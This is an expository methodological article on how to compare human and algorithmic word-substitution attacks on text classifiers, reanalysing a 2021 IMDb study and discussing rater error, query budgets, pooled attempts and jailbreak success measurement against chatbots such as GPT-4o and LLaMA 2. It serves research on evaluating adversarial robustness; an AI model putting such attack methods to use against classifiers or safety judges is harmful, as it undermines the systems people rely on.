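Automatic measures of meaning have similar problems. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a text with random common words, the sentence encoder's similarity score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the text kept its original label. However, Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted substitutions more often when the scores were higher.

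### How rater errors can distort a comparison

Raters make mistakes too, and these do the most harm when they are more common for one attacker than for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. A judge there decides whether each attempt worked. The same formula applies to raters who decide whether a successful attack kept its label:

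expected measured share = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of valid texts. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of valid texts that raters accept, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of invalid texts that they accept.

Suppose a person and an algorithm each fool the model on 60% of texts, and 30% of each attacker's successful texts are valid. Raters accept 90% of the valid texts from either attacker as valid. But they also accept 20% of the person's invalid texts, perhaps because the edits read smoothly, and only 5% of the algorithm's.

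| | Person | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| True share of valid texts (α) | 30% | 30% |
| Valid texts accepted | 0.9 × 0.30 = 27% | 0.9 × 0.30 = 27% |
| Invalid texts accepted | 0.2 × 0.70 = 14% | 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% |
| Measured share | 41% | 30.5% |
| Measured valid success rate (true rate 18%) | 24.6% | 18.3% |

The human attacker appears clearly better than the automated attack, although the two are equally good. Testing more texts would only make the wrong answer more precise. The comparison can still be wrong even if raters are equally accurate overall. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate for two systems and the true attack success rate is 50% for both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

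The bias could also go the other way. Raters who can't understand a garbled sentence may judge the sentiment from the rest of the review, and so accept an algorithm's edit that destroyed the only clear statement of it. We can't tell from the 2021 data which effect is larger.

If researchers know both error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the person in the example, this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30, the correct value. The 2023 survey's results can be roughly corrected in the same way. Its participants mislabelled 11.2% of unaltered texts. If they made mistakes at the same rate on altered texts, the attacks had changed the label of about 22% of them, rather than the 28% that participants labelled incorrectly. But altered texts are probably harder to judge, so the true figure could be even lower.

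Researchers can use unaltered reviews with known labels to estimate how often raters accept a valid text, but not how often they accept an invalid one. To estimate the second rate, they need altered texts whose correct answer they trust. A few careful readers could discuss a random sample of each attacker's texts without knowing who produced them, and the researchers could compare these readers' decisions with the ordinary ratings. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each attack method, which in a study of word substitution means separate error rates for people and for every algorithm.

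### Language models as raters

Language models can label thousands of texts cheaply, without the fatigue that affects human annotators. Guo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge texts that five attacks had produced against a BERT classifier. They measured how often GPT-4o gave a text its true label and how often it classed the text as fully understood.

| Attack | Short reviews: GPT-4o | Short reviews: people | IMDb: GPT-4o | IMDb: people |
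|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The percentages of correct labels from GPT-4o and the ten volunteers never differ by more than about four points. This is encouraging, but they judged different texts, because the attacks could make more queries when producing the volunteers' set. Similar percentages can also occur when two judges disagree about individual texts. If GPT-4o and the volunteers each mislabelled 10% of the same set, they might have mislabelled the same texts or entirely different ones.

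The other measure is harder to interpret. GPT-4o classed 68.0% of LBA's IMDb reviews as fully understood but only 15.5% of its news texts. Guo and colleagues don't give the figures for unaltered texts, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the attack caused.

*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) used a better design for comparing human and AI raters. ChatGPT and three English teachers answered the same questions about fluency and meaning for 100 pairs of original and altered news titles from each of three attacks, including TextFooler and BAE. This lets researchers compare the ratings text by text, though three teachers are too few to represent ordinary readers.

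A language model used to rate altered texts is also a text classifier, so a word-substitution attack may fool it too. When Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model directly, they changed its answer on 71.7% of the short reviews. If a language model's label for an altered text differs from the original label, either the attack changed the sentiment or it fooled the rater as well as the target. The rating stage is meant to tell these cases apart, and only people can do that. The risk is smaller when the attack targeted a different model, as in Guo and colleagues' ratings, but some adversarial examples fool several models.

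The risk is greater still if the attacker is also a language model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models used as judges favour their own output. A model that replaces "dullest" with "simplest" may also accept that substitution as a rater. Its error rates would then differ between human and machine attackers, which would distort the comparison. A newer, more capable model would not necessarily remove this bias.

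To reduce the work, a language model could label every text, while people label only a random sample from each attacker and every text where the model disagrees with the original label. Researchers could use the random sample to estimate how often the model wrongly accepts each attacker's invalid texts, then correct the totals. The model should come from a different developer than both the attacker and the target, and the researchers should publish its prompt and exact version.

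## Giving people and algorithms the same information and budget

Even with perfect ratings, a comparison is unfair if a person gets 15 tries at a review and an algorithm gets 500, or if one of them is allowed to change the original meaning more. The gap between their valid success rates then reflects those conditions as well as their skill.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem in statistical terms. The success rate from a study is an *estimate*, because it comes from particular texts and attackers. The *estimand* is the quantity in the wider population that researchers want to know, such as the probability that a randomly chosen crowdworker, given 15 tries, fools the model on a randomly chosen film review without changing its label. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if their estimands are. Their analogy is a trial that compares survival after two years on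 a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Even if adding patients made the difference statistically significant, it wouldn't show that the new treatment is better.

To define an estimand, they ask researchers to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions. In word substitution, the goals correspond to the texts under attack, and the conditions include the permitted edits and the budget. The 2021 experiment meets only some of these requirements.

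| What should match | People | Algorithms | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 170 film reviews | The same 170 | Yes |
| Target model | RoBERTa, trained on IMDb | The same model | Yes |
| Permitted edits | Replacing single words | Replacing single words | Nearly |
| Rules on meaning and grammar | A written instruction | Different filters for each attack | No |
| Feedback | Label, confidence and saliency colours | Label and confidence | Partly |
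| Stopping rule | At least 15 submissions, with the first success counting | First success or end of search | Partly |
| Budget | As long as people were willing to continue | As many queries as the search used | No |

Mozes and colleagues chose BAE-R so that people and algorithms would be allowed the same edits, but the rules still differ slightly. The algorithms can't change stop words or change the same word twice, while the 2021 paper mentions no such limits for people.

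The rules on preserving meaning differed much more. People had an instruction to follow, TextFooler and BAE-R had numerical thresholds, and SememePSO had no similarity threshold. TextFooler's success dropped steeply under stricter constraints, which suggests that this mismatch alone could outweigh any difference in skill. The mismatch affects valid success rates less, because edits that raters reject don't count towards them. But strict rules can still lower an attacker's valid success rate by filtering out valid edits.

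People and algorithms don't need identical treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition but different procedures for English and French. Similarly, people can have a practice round and a screen with buttons, but researchers should describe any help that affects the result and count it toward the budget. In their 2026 experiment, Pfründer and colleagues kept most conditions equal by giving people and a language model the same instructions, the same feedback and at most ten attempts.

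### The query counts from 2021

In their 2022 paper, Mozes and colleagues report how many queries each attacker needed, counting only attacks that kept the review's sentiment. Successful human attacks took 10.9 queries on average, while the algorithms took between 293 and about 141,000. Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are "considerably more efficient" at generating valid adversarial examples, and call this the most striking finding of the experiment.

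An average over successes leaves out the queries that attackers spent on failures. An attacker who succeeds quickly on one review in ten and gives up on the rest would look very efficient by this measure. A better one spreads the cost of all attempts over the valid successes:

queries per valid success = average queries per attempt / valid success rate

People succeeded in 49% of attempts, after about 10.9 queries, and failed in the other 51%, after about 17.5, for an average of 14.3 queries per attempt. About 28% of attempts were valid successes, so people used roughly 50 queries per valid success.

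| Attacker | Queries per success | Queries per failure | Valid success rate | Queries per valid success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.9 | 17.5 | 28% | 50 |
| BAE | 293 | 436 | 35% | 1,060 |
| TextFooler | 515 | 1,821 | 92% | 570 |
| Genetic | 3,558 | 8,069 | 33% | 19,300 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 | No failures | 82% | 172,000 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the published rates. They assume that attacks that changed the sentiment took as many queries as those that preserved it. TextFooler's figure for failures comes from a single review.

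Counting the queries from failed attacks changes how the algorithms rank. BAE needs the fewest queries when it succeeds, but it fails so often that it needs almost twice as many queries as TextFooler for each valid success. People still need far fewer than either algorithm.

### The queries behind the colours

The human query count also omits the queries used to compute the saliency colours, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Computing the colours for a review takes at least one query per word.

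If a review has 150 words, the colours add at least 150 queries to the 10.9 that people used in a successful attack, for a total of about 161. BAE's 293 queries are then 1.8 times the human total instead of 27 times. For a review of 215 words, the average length on IMDb, BAE uses only 1.3 times as many queries as people. Mozes and colleagues don't report the average length of the 170 reviews, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

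If we include failures, people's advantage over TextFooler disappears. At 150 words per review, people need about 164 queries per attempt, or roughly 580 per valid success, compared with TextFooler's 570. The paper doesn't make clear whether the interface recalculated the colours after every submission. If it did, a successful human attack would take over 1,600 queries, about three times as many as TextFooler.

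This correction is a little unfair to people, because TextFooler and BAE-R also spend about one query per word on ranking, and their totals include those queries. Subtracting 150 from each total leaves about 140 queries for testing replacements with BAE-R and 365 with TextFooler, compared with 11 for people. So people seem to need far fewer trials of actual words. A fluent speaker can consider ten substitutes, reject nine and submit one, but the query count includes only the one submitted.

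Query counts also leave out the computation that algorithms do on the attacker's own computer, where BAE-R, for example, runs BERT and a sentence encoder. The 2021 paper describes people as matching the algorithms "at a fraction of the computational costs", but it counted queries and did not measure computation.

One objection to counting the colours is that people may have ignored them. The 2022 analysis found almost no correlation between a word's saliency and how early people replaced it (−0.05), so they evidently didn't follow TextFooler's order, from most to least important word. Valid attacks did succeed more often when the replaced words had higher average saliency (a correlation of 0.26). But this could happen even if nobody looked at the colours, since saliency measures how much the model's output changes when a word is removed.

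The cleanest solution is to test a group without colours. If its members did as well as the others, the figure of 11 queries would still be valid. Until then, it's safer to count every query whose result the attacker could see.

### Limiting the algorithms to a human budget

Mozes and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion of limitations than in their conclusions. They warn that directly comparing the success rates of people and algorithms might be misleading, because people can't realistically make thousands of attempts on one text. They suggest testing the algorithms with the same number of iterations as people.

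A literal version of this test would be no fairer. With 11 queries on a 150-word review, TextFooler would check the original text, delete ten words one at a time, and run out before it had finished ranking the words or tried any replacements. Its success rate would be zero only because it was designed for a larger budget.

It would be better to let TextFooler make 161 queries, the human total including those used to compute the colours. Alternatively, researchers could give it the saliencies that people saw, without counting the queries behind them, and allow 11 queries for replacements. TextFooler would probably still do badly in the second test, because it may try up to 50 substitutes for the first word before moving on. An algorithm designed for so few queries would choose one promising substitute for each of the 11 most salient words, perhaps with the help of a language model, and test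 them one after another. Comparing people with that algorithm would be much more interesting than comparing them with a version of TextFooler that stops halfway through.

### What attacks achieve on small budgets

Researchers have since designed attacks for small query budgets, but none for a budget as small as 11 queries. Guo and colleagues set three budgets for each dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs. For IMDb reviews, the budgets were 400, 700 and 1,000. They counted every query, including those an attack makes to find its starting point.

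They tested LBA, their own attack, on a BERT classifier alongside four other attacks that receive only the model's label. They also tested TextFooler and TextBugger, which use the model's confidence to rank words.

| Queries allowed per IMDb review | TextFooler's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Label-only attacks' success rate | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
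| 400 | 40.3% | 44.8% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 700 | 66.0% | 69.8% | 88.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they all start by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes, then putting back as many of the original words as they can. They use the rest of the budget to improve a text that already fools the model. LBA's advantage over the other four is therefore in quality. With 400 queries, it changed 4.2% of the words, while the others changed between 14% and 23%.

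TextFooler works in the opposite direction. It first uses queries to find which words to change, so a small budget may run out before it has changed enough of them. The gap is even wider on short reviews. With 50 queries, TextFooler fooled the model on 13.7% of them, while the label-only attacks fooled it on 90.7%. With the same budget, the label-only attacks also changed the answers of three large language models on most short reviews (90% for LLaMA 2, 97% for Vicuna and 72% for GPT-4o).

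These are attack success rates, so they may include texts that no longer fit their original label. For the IMDb texts that LBA made with 700 queries, multiplying the 88.8% success rate by the volunteers' labeling accuracy of 90.6% gives a valid success rate of about 80%. For short reviews at 100 queries, the same calculation gives about 66%. Both figures are rough because the volunteers saw only 50 texts from each dataset.

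Even so, 80% is far above the human attackers' 28%, and LBA had less information, without access to the model's confidence. These results don't establish that algorithms are now as efficient as people, because Guo and colleagues used different texts and a different target model, and 700 queries is over four times the human total with colours included. A better test would be to attack the 170 reviews from the human study with a budget of about 160 queries and, as the target, the original RoBERTa model or a retrained one that the human edits also fool.

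### Success at every budget

No single budget suits both people and algorithms, so a study should report a curve showing the share of all attacked texts on which the attacker has achieved a valid success after each number of queries. The total includes texts that the attacker never manages to change.

In a made-up case, people might reach 20% after five queries and 28% after 15. TextFooler would stay at zero while it ranked the words, catch up at 300 queries and pass 90% at 1,500. People would therefore do better with a budget of 20 queries, but TextFooler would do better with 2,000. It would be worth drawing the human curve twice, with and without the queries for the colours.

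TextFooler needs only one run per text because it makes the same choices at every budget. The program only has to record when each attack succeeded, and raters only have to judge the first successful version. LBA needs more work because it keeps revising the text after its first success. The researchers would have to save its best version at each budget and have raters judge every saved version.

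The human curve is harder to interpret because people choose when to stop. Suppose 100 people attack one review each, and 40 succeed within 15 queries. Of the other 60, 50 give up and 10 continue, and 5 of those 10 succeed by the 30th query. The raw curve rises only from 40% to 45%, but if all 60 had continued and succeeded at the same rate, it would have reached 70%. That figure is probably too high, since the people who continue are likely to be the ones with ideas left. Asking people to continue to 30 queries on a random subset of reviews, and paying them for the extra time, would give a more reliable estimate.

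Researchers have to plan for this before they collect data. Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences between success rates are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers logged the attempts in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

### Time and money

A count of queries is most relevant when queries are expensive or risky. Guo and colleagues mention both the cost of using a commercial service and the danger that many similar inputs will expose the attacker. In these cases, the queries used to compute the colours should count in full, because a company that receives 150 copies of a review, each with a different word missing, has as much reason to be suspicious as one that receives 150 copies with different words replaced.

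When an attacker can query a model freely, time and money matter more, and people are slower and more expensive than algorithms. In 2021, people took a recorded average of 111 minutes for four reviews, or roughly 100 minutes per valid success. That figure is probably too high, because the recorded time may include breaks and people had to keep submitting versions after they had succeeded. But even the slowest algorithms, Genetic and SememePSO, can be faster, taking about six minutes per review in Morris and colleagues' timings.

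The payment of USD 12.40 per session works out to USD 3.10 per review, or about USD 11 per valid success, before any fees or the cost of raters. People would be cheaper than TextFooler only if a service charged more than about two cents per query and the queries used to produce the colours were free. If the attacker has to pay for those queries too, people need about as many queries as TextFooler, and the attacker must also pay their wages.

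*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* used a better method for measuring human time. Contractors clocked in, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity or when they closed the page. For their main comparison of classifiers, the researchers divided the total time spent rewriting texts by the number of successes, which included the time spent on failed attempts. They also gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier each day, so contractors spent about the same amount of effort on each classifier, and a few strong contractors couldn't make one classifier look weak.

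### People with tools

The same researchers' highlighting and menu of substitutes made contractors faster. The table gives each average time with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Classifier under attack | Minutes per success without the tool | Minutes per success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| Hardened with earlier attacks | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

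The tool cut the time by 35% for the original classifier and by 41% for the hardened one. The intervals with and without the tool don't overlap, so the savings are unlikely to be due to chance, though the size of the second is uncertain because of the wide interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

A person with this tool can work faster than one without it, but uses many more queries and has more information about the classifier. A language model proposed the words in the menu, and to sort them, the tool had to query the classifier with words that the contractor might never choose. The highlighting used the classifier's gradients, which an attacker with black-box access can't see.

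The saliency colours that Mozes and colleagues used in 2021 were a simpler tool of the same kind, so their participants already had some algorithmic help. That is reasonable, since a real attacker would probably use whatever tools were available. But researchers should treat a person with a tool as a separate type of attacker and report both the time taken and the number of queries.

Researchers should also test the tool without a person. A program could go through the highlighted words and always choose the first substitute on the menu. If it achieved the same valid success rate as people using the menu, the people would have added very little. If it fooled the model just as often but changed the label more often, the people's contribution would be judging which words fit.

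### Counting several people as one attacker

Two studies can match on every item in the table and still produce incomparable success rates if they combine attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in research on jailbreaks. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings a chatbot uses to generate its answers, and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a specially constructed ending to the prompt. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one response to each harmful request, while Generation Exploitation generated 392 and used the most promising one, so in effect it succeeded if any of them worked.

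Even a weak method looks strong with 392 tries, because a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% probability of working at least once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of a set of unaltered harmful requests 50 times to a version of LLaMA 2, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though it used a different judge.

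The same thing happens if several people attack each review and the researchers count a success whenever any of them succeeds. If each person has a probability *p* of success on every review, and their attempts are independent, the pooled rate for *K* people is:

pooled rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Starting from the valid success rate of 28% in the 2021 experiment, the pooled rate rises quickly.

| People per review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
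|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled valid success rate | 28% | 48% | 63% | 81% | 93% |

Two people attacking each review would beat a single run of BAE, which had a valid success rate of about 35%. Eight would match TextFooler's 92%, even though no individual would be any better at the task. The 2021 study avoided this problem by giving each review to one person.

The gain is smaller when some reviews are harder than others. If each person had a 50% chance on half of the reviews and a 6% chance on the other half, the average would still be 28%, but five people would have a pooled rate of 62% instead of 81%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied how randomly a chatbot chose its words. The success rate for a single try stayed around 20% for all but the most random settings. The rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose substantially, because more randomness gave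 a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before.

A pooled human rate is still a reasonable measure of whether a valid attack on a text exists. To compare it with an algorithm, researchers should give the algorithm the same number of runs and count the queries from all of them. This works for Genetic, which makes random choices and may succeed on its second run after failing on its first. Repeating TextFooler gives the same result every time, so researchers could instead run it with several thresholds or pool it with other algorithms.

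Choosing the best attacker after seeing the results has a similar effect. If all 43 people in the 2021 experiment had been equally skilled, with a 49% chance of fooling the model on each review, two or three of them would have fooled it on all four of their reviews by luck. Researchers would have to test these people on new reviews to find out whether they were better than the rest. An algorithm that comes out ahead on 170 reviews is less likely to have done so by luck, but it was still picked as the best of four, and nobody picked out the best people in the same way. The 2021 paper therefore compares an average crowdworker with a selected algorithm when it concludes that people are no better than the best algorithms.

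## What the 2021 word-substitution experiment found

In the 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues, 43 crowdworkers and four algorithms tried to fool RoBERTa-base by substituting words in the same 170 IMDb film reviews. The model labelled 93.8% of unseen reviews correctly.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate | Naturalness lost (points out of 5) | Texts with more grammar errors than the original | Words changed |
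|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | about 28% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 7.5% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | about 33% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 6.9% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | about 35% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 4.0% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | about 92% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 8.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | about 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 5.4% |

The paper doesn't report the valid success rate, which is the product of the two columns before it. The figures for naturalness and changed words cover only successful attacks that kept the text's sentiment, while the grammar figures cover both successful and failed attacks. Genetic's negative naturalness figure means that raters found its texts slightly more natural than the originals.

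People fooled the model more often than Genetic and BAE did, but they had the fewest valid successes because so many of their edits changed the sentiment. TextFooler and SememePSO did far better than the rest on both measures. TextFooler's 92% also suggests that valid attacks exist for about nine in ten of these reviews, if "valid" means only that readers still see the original sentiment.

### How many valid human attacks there were

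People fooled the model on 83 reviews, and 58% of those would be 48 valid attacks. The true number is probably nearer 40, because the 58% excludes reviews whose sentiment ratings were tied at 3.0. The confidence intervals that Mozes and colleagues report for naturalness give a rough idea of how many ties each attacker had, since the width of an interval depends mainly on the number of texts used to calculate it.

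Working backwards with the standard formula gives about 40 valid human successes, 48 for Genetic, 51 for BAE, 145 for TextFooler and 128 for SememePSO. Adding similar estimates for the failed attacks gives a total of 667 texts, close to the 675 implied by the paper's statistical test. By this estimate, about 14 of the 83 human successes were ties (17%), compared with about 13 of TextFooler's 169 (8%). Dropping ties therefore seems to have made the human results look slightly better. If ties count as failures, the order stays the same, with valid success rates of about 24% for people, 28% for Genetic, 30% for BAE, 85% for TextFooler and 75% for SememePSO.

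The algorithms' attack success rates may also be based on slightly fewer than 170 reviews. No whole number of reviews out of 170 gives 43.0% (73 gives 42.9% and 74 gives 43.5%), but 71 out of 165 does, and 165 also fits the rates for Genetic and TextFooler. TextAttack skips any text that the model already misclassifies, which could explain the missing five. If those five were counted as successes for the human attackers, excluding them would lower the human success rate only slightly, from 48.8% to 47%.

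### Naturalness

Mozes and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in naturalness between people's successful attacks and those of any algorithm, and concluded that the texts were similarly natural. But with only about 40 human texts, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

The next table restates their comparisons. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the human texts lost more naturalness than the algorithm's. The 90% intervals are approximate conversions of the published 99.75% intervals.

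| People compared with | Difference | 99.75% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 0.55 | −0.12 to 1.22 | 0.19 to 0.91 |
| BAE | 0.23 | −0.42 to 0.88 | −0.12 to 0.58 |
| TextFooler | −0.13 | −0.67 to 0.41 | −0.42 to 0.16 |
| SememePSO | 0.26 | −0.30 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.56 |

The human texts did worse than those of three algorithms and better than only TextFooler's. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one, so the published interval for Genetic ranges from a slight human advantage to a very large disadvantage.

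The intervals are wide partly because Mozes and colleagues adjusted for 20 comparisons, which reduces the risk of reporting a difference that isn't there. That adjustment is sensible when a paper claims differences, but it also makes similarity easier to claim. Without it, the 95% interval for the comparison with Genetic would run from about 0.12 to 0.98, entirely on the side where people did worse. With several comparisons, this wouldn't prove a difference either, but it is a poor basis for calling the two attackers equal.

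An *equivalence test* is the right tool for a claim of similarity. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, such as half a standard deviation (roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale). They then check whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With the 0.6-point margin, people test as equivalent to TextFooler but not to the other three attacks. With a stricter margin of 0.3 points, they don't test as equivalent to any of the four.

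A Bayes factor is another way to look for evidence of no difference. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had a language model rewrite invented personal stories so that they would seem true. Raters judged how well each version matched a summary of the events. Average scores were 3.89 for true stories, 3.83 for rewrites aimed at human judges and 3.85 for rewrites aimed at a classifier. The differences were not statistically significant, and the Bayes factor was 43, meaning that the results were 43 times as probable under a model with no difference as under the alternative. The exact figure depends on what the alternative assumes about the likely size of a difference, so researchers should report that assumption too.

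The 2021 comparison also uses a different set of reviews for each attacker. TextFooler's average comes from about 145 reviews and the human average from about 40, which may have been the easiest to edit without making them sound odd. Comparing two attackers only on reviews where both had a valid success would be better, though it would leave even fewer texts.

Among attacks that failed to fool the model, people's texts lost significantly less naturalness than BAE's (0.14 points versus 1.30). This was the only significant difference in naturalness involving people.

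### Grammar and the number of changed words

Mozes and colleagues report that people introduced fewer grammatical errors than most of the automated attacks. This is true of the share of texts that gained errors, where only SememePSO did better. On the average number of errors per review, people came third with 11.2. SememePSO averaged 11.0, Genetic 11.1, TextFooler 11.7 and BAE 15.0, compared with 10.8 for the original reviews. Only BAE's average differed significantly from the others, and the grammar checker misses many of the errors that word substitution causes, so the small differences among the other four attackers mean little.

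BAE's 92.4% probably reflects a real tendency to introduce errors. Its substitutions include "udge" for "put" and "eses" for "guess", which any spelling checker would flag. The figure includes failed attempts, which made up more than half of the total and tend to contain more changes. But even if every failed text gained errors, about 60 of the 73 successful texts must have gained them too.

People changed an average of 7.5% of the words in a text, compared with 4.0% for BAE. In a 200-word review, that would be 15 words for people and eight for BAE. The human figure has a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, which is larger than the average, so some people must have changed a few words and others a large part of the review. Across all the attacks, texts with more changed words tended to get lower naturalness ratings (a correlation of −0.31).

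### How later papers describe these results

In the conclusion of their 2021 paper, Mozes and colleagues write that human examples preserve sentiment less well than machine-generated ones. In the discussion, which is vaguer, they consider success, meaning and naturalness together and write that people and algorithms "do not differ much".

Later papers make stronger claims about the experiment. Mozes and colleagues (2022) write that people are less successful at first sight, but that human examples "do not differ from automated ones" once constraints on sentiment, grammar and naturalness apply. Kleinberg and colleagues describe people as "better at preserving semantics". Pfründer and colleagues write that, under validity constraints, the share of valid automated attacks dropped sharply while human ones "remained valid more often". Bennett Kleinberg co-wrote all four papers, so readers would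 have little reason to doubt these summaries.

The published sentiment figures contradict them. Requiring the sentiment to stay the same removes 42% of the human successes, 18% of BAE's and SememePSO's, 14% of Genetic's and 7% of TextFooler's. The human success rate drops the most, and people go from third place to last. The 2021 paper found no significant difference in naturalness, but it compared only texts that had already passed the sentiment check. That comparison leaves out a much larger share of the human successes than of TextFooler's.

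It isn't clear why the summaries differ so much from the results. The sharp drop they describe in valid automated attacks resembles what Morris and colleagues found when they tightened TextFooler's constraints, but no people took part in that test, and the 2021 experiment ran the algorithms only at their default settings. The claim about semantics may come from the 2022 analysis, in which people's substitutes were closer in meaning to the replaced words than most algorithms' substitutes were. That analysis left out every text that had failed the sentiment check, so it can't show that people preserve meaning better overall.

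The 2026 study does not support the idea that human edits are more often valid, either. All 70 rewrites that Pfründer and colleagues removed after their validity check were written by people rather than the language model.

### Why so many human edits changed the sentiment

TextFooler attacked the same reviews, fooled the model on nearly all of them, and kept the sentiment in 93% of cases, so ambiguous reviews can't be the main reason. Careless raters are also an unlikely explanation, because the successful human edits moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms. Random mistakes would affect every attacker's texts and rarely produce a gap that large.

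The simplest explanation is that many attackers changed the review's opinion. Substitutions listed in the 2022 paper include "worst" to "best", "bad" to "great" and "love" to "hate". Mozes and colleagues had already excluded the texts that raters did not give their original label, and those texts presumably contain more such swaps.

The algorithms also replaced words with their opposites. SememePSO changed "amazing" to "horrid", TextFooler changed "worst" to "greatest" and BAE changed "bad" to "good". People may have done more damage by changing several opinion words in the same direction. Someone who wants the model to classify a review as positive can see which words make it negative and replace them all, but TextFooler doesn't coordinate its replacements this way.

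People may also have made sentiment-changing edits when they ran out of good synonyms. BAE fails when none of its permitted candidates works, but a person can always submit a worse word. If so, these edits should be most common on reviews where BAE and Genetic failed. Anyone could test this with the published data, which cover the same reviews for every attacker.

A small group of attackers could also have made the edits that changed the sentiment. There were between 29 and 35 of these among the successful human edits, depending on how many were ties. Each person attacked about four reviews, so nine people who misunderstood or ignored the rule could have produced them all. The 58% average would then describe neither those nine nor the careful majority, and better training or screening might raise it a great deal. If nearly everyone produced one such edit, the task itself would be the more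 likely cause.

### How certain the differences are

A success rate from 170 reviews has a margin of error. If all 170 human attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the human rate of 48.8% would be:

48.8% ± 1.96 × √(0.488 × 0.512 / 170) = 48.8% ± 7.5 points

The attempts weren't independent, because each person supplied about four of them. A skilled attacker may succeed on all four reviews and a weak one on none, so a fourth attempt by the same person adds less information than an attempt by somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

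design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts by the same person. Mozes and colleagues don't report *ρ*. If we assume it is 0.2, with 3.95 attempts per person, the design effect is 1.59. The margin then grows to about 9.5 points, and the 170 attempts are equivalent to 107 independent ones.

The human rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 58%. BAE's 43.0% is well inside that range and Genetic's 38.2% is just outside it. But the algorithms' rates would also change with a different sample of reviews, so the next table gives rough 95% intervals for the difference between the human rate and each algorithm's rate. These intervals include the correction for repeated attempts but ignore that the humans and algorithms attacked the same reviews.

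| People minus | Attack success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | +6 points (−6 to 18) | −7 points (−18 to 4) |
| Genetic | +11 points (−1 to 23) | −5 points (−16 to 6) |
| TextFooler | −51 points (−60 to −41) | −64 points (−74 to −55) |
| SememePSO | −51 points (−61 to −42) | −54 points (−64 to −43) |

People's lead over BAE could easily be due to chance, and their lead over Genetic is statistically borderline. People did worse than both on valid successes, but that difference could also be due to chance. People, BAE and Genetic can therefore reasonably be treated as roughly tied, though the data would also fit a gap of more than ten points. No plausible correction would close the gap between people and TextFooler or SememePSO.

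The evidence that people preserved the sentiment less often than BAE is stronger than the evidence that they fooled the model more often. People preserved it 58% of the time and BAE 82%, a difference of 24 points with an interval of roughly 9 to 39. The paper reports significance tests for naturalness, changed words and grammar errors, but not for this difference, which matters more for validity.

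These intervals cover only chance variation in people and reviews, not the effect of choosing a different target model, which may be just as large. When Morris and colleagues ran the same algorithms on 100 IMDb reviews with a BERT model as the target, Genetic succeeded on 46.7% and BAE on 55.6%. Both rates are much higher than in the 2021 experiment, and BAE's is higher than the human rate. People might also have done better against BERT, but they weren't asked to attack it.

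### How to analyse such an experiment

All the attackers worked on the same reviews, so the best way to compare two of them is review by review. A *paired test*, such as McNemar's test, uses only the reviews on which one attacker succeeded and the other failed, because the rest don't help to decide which is better.

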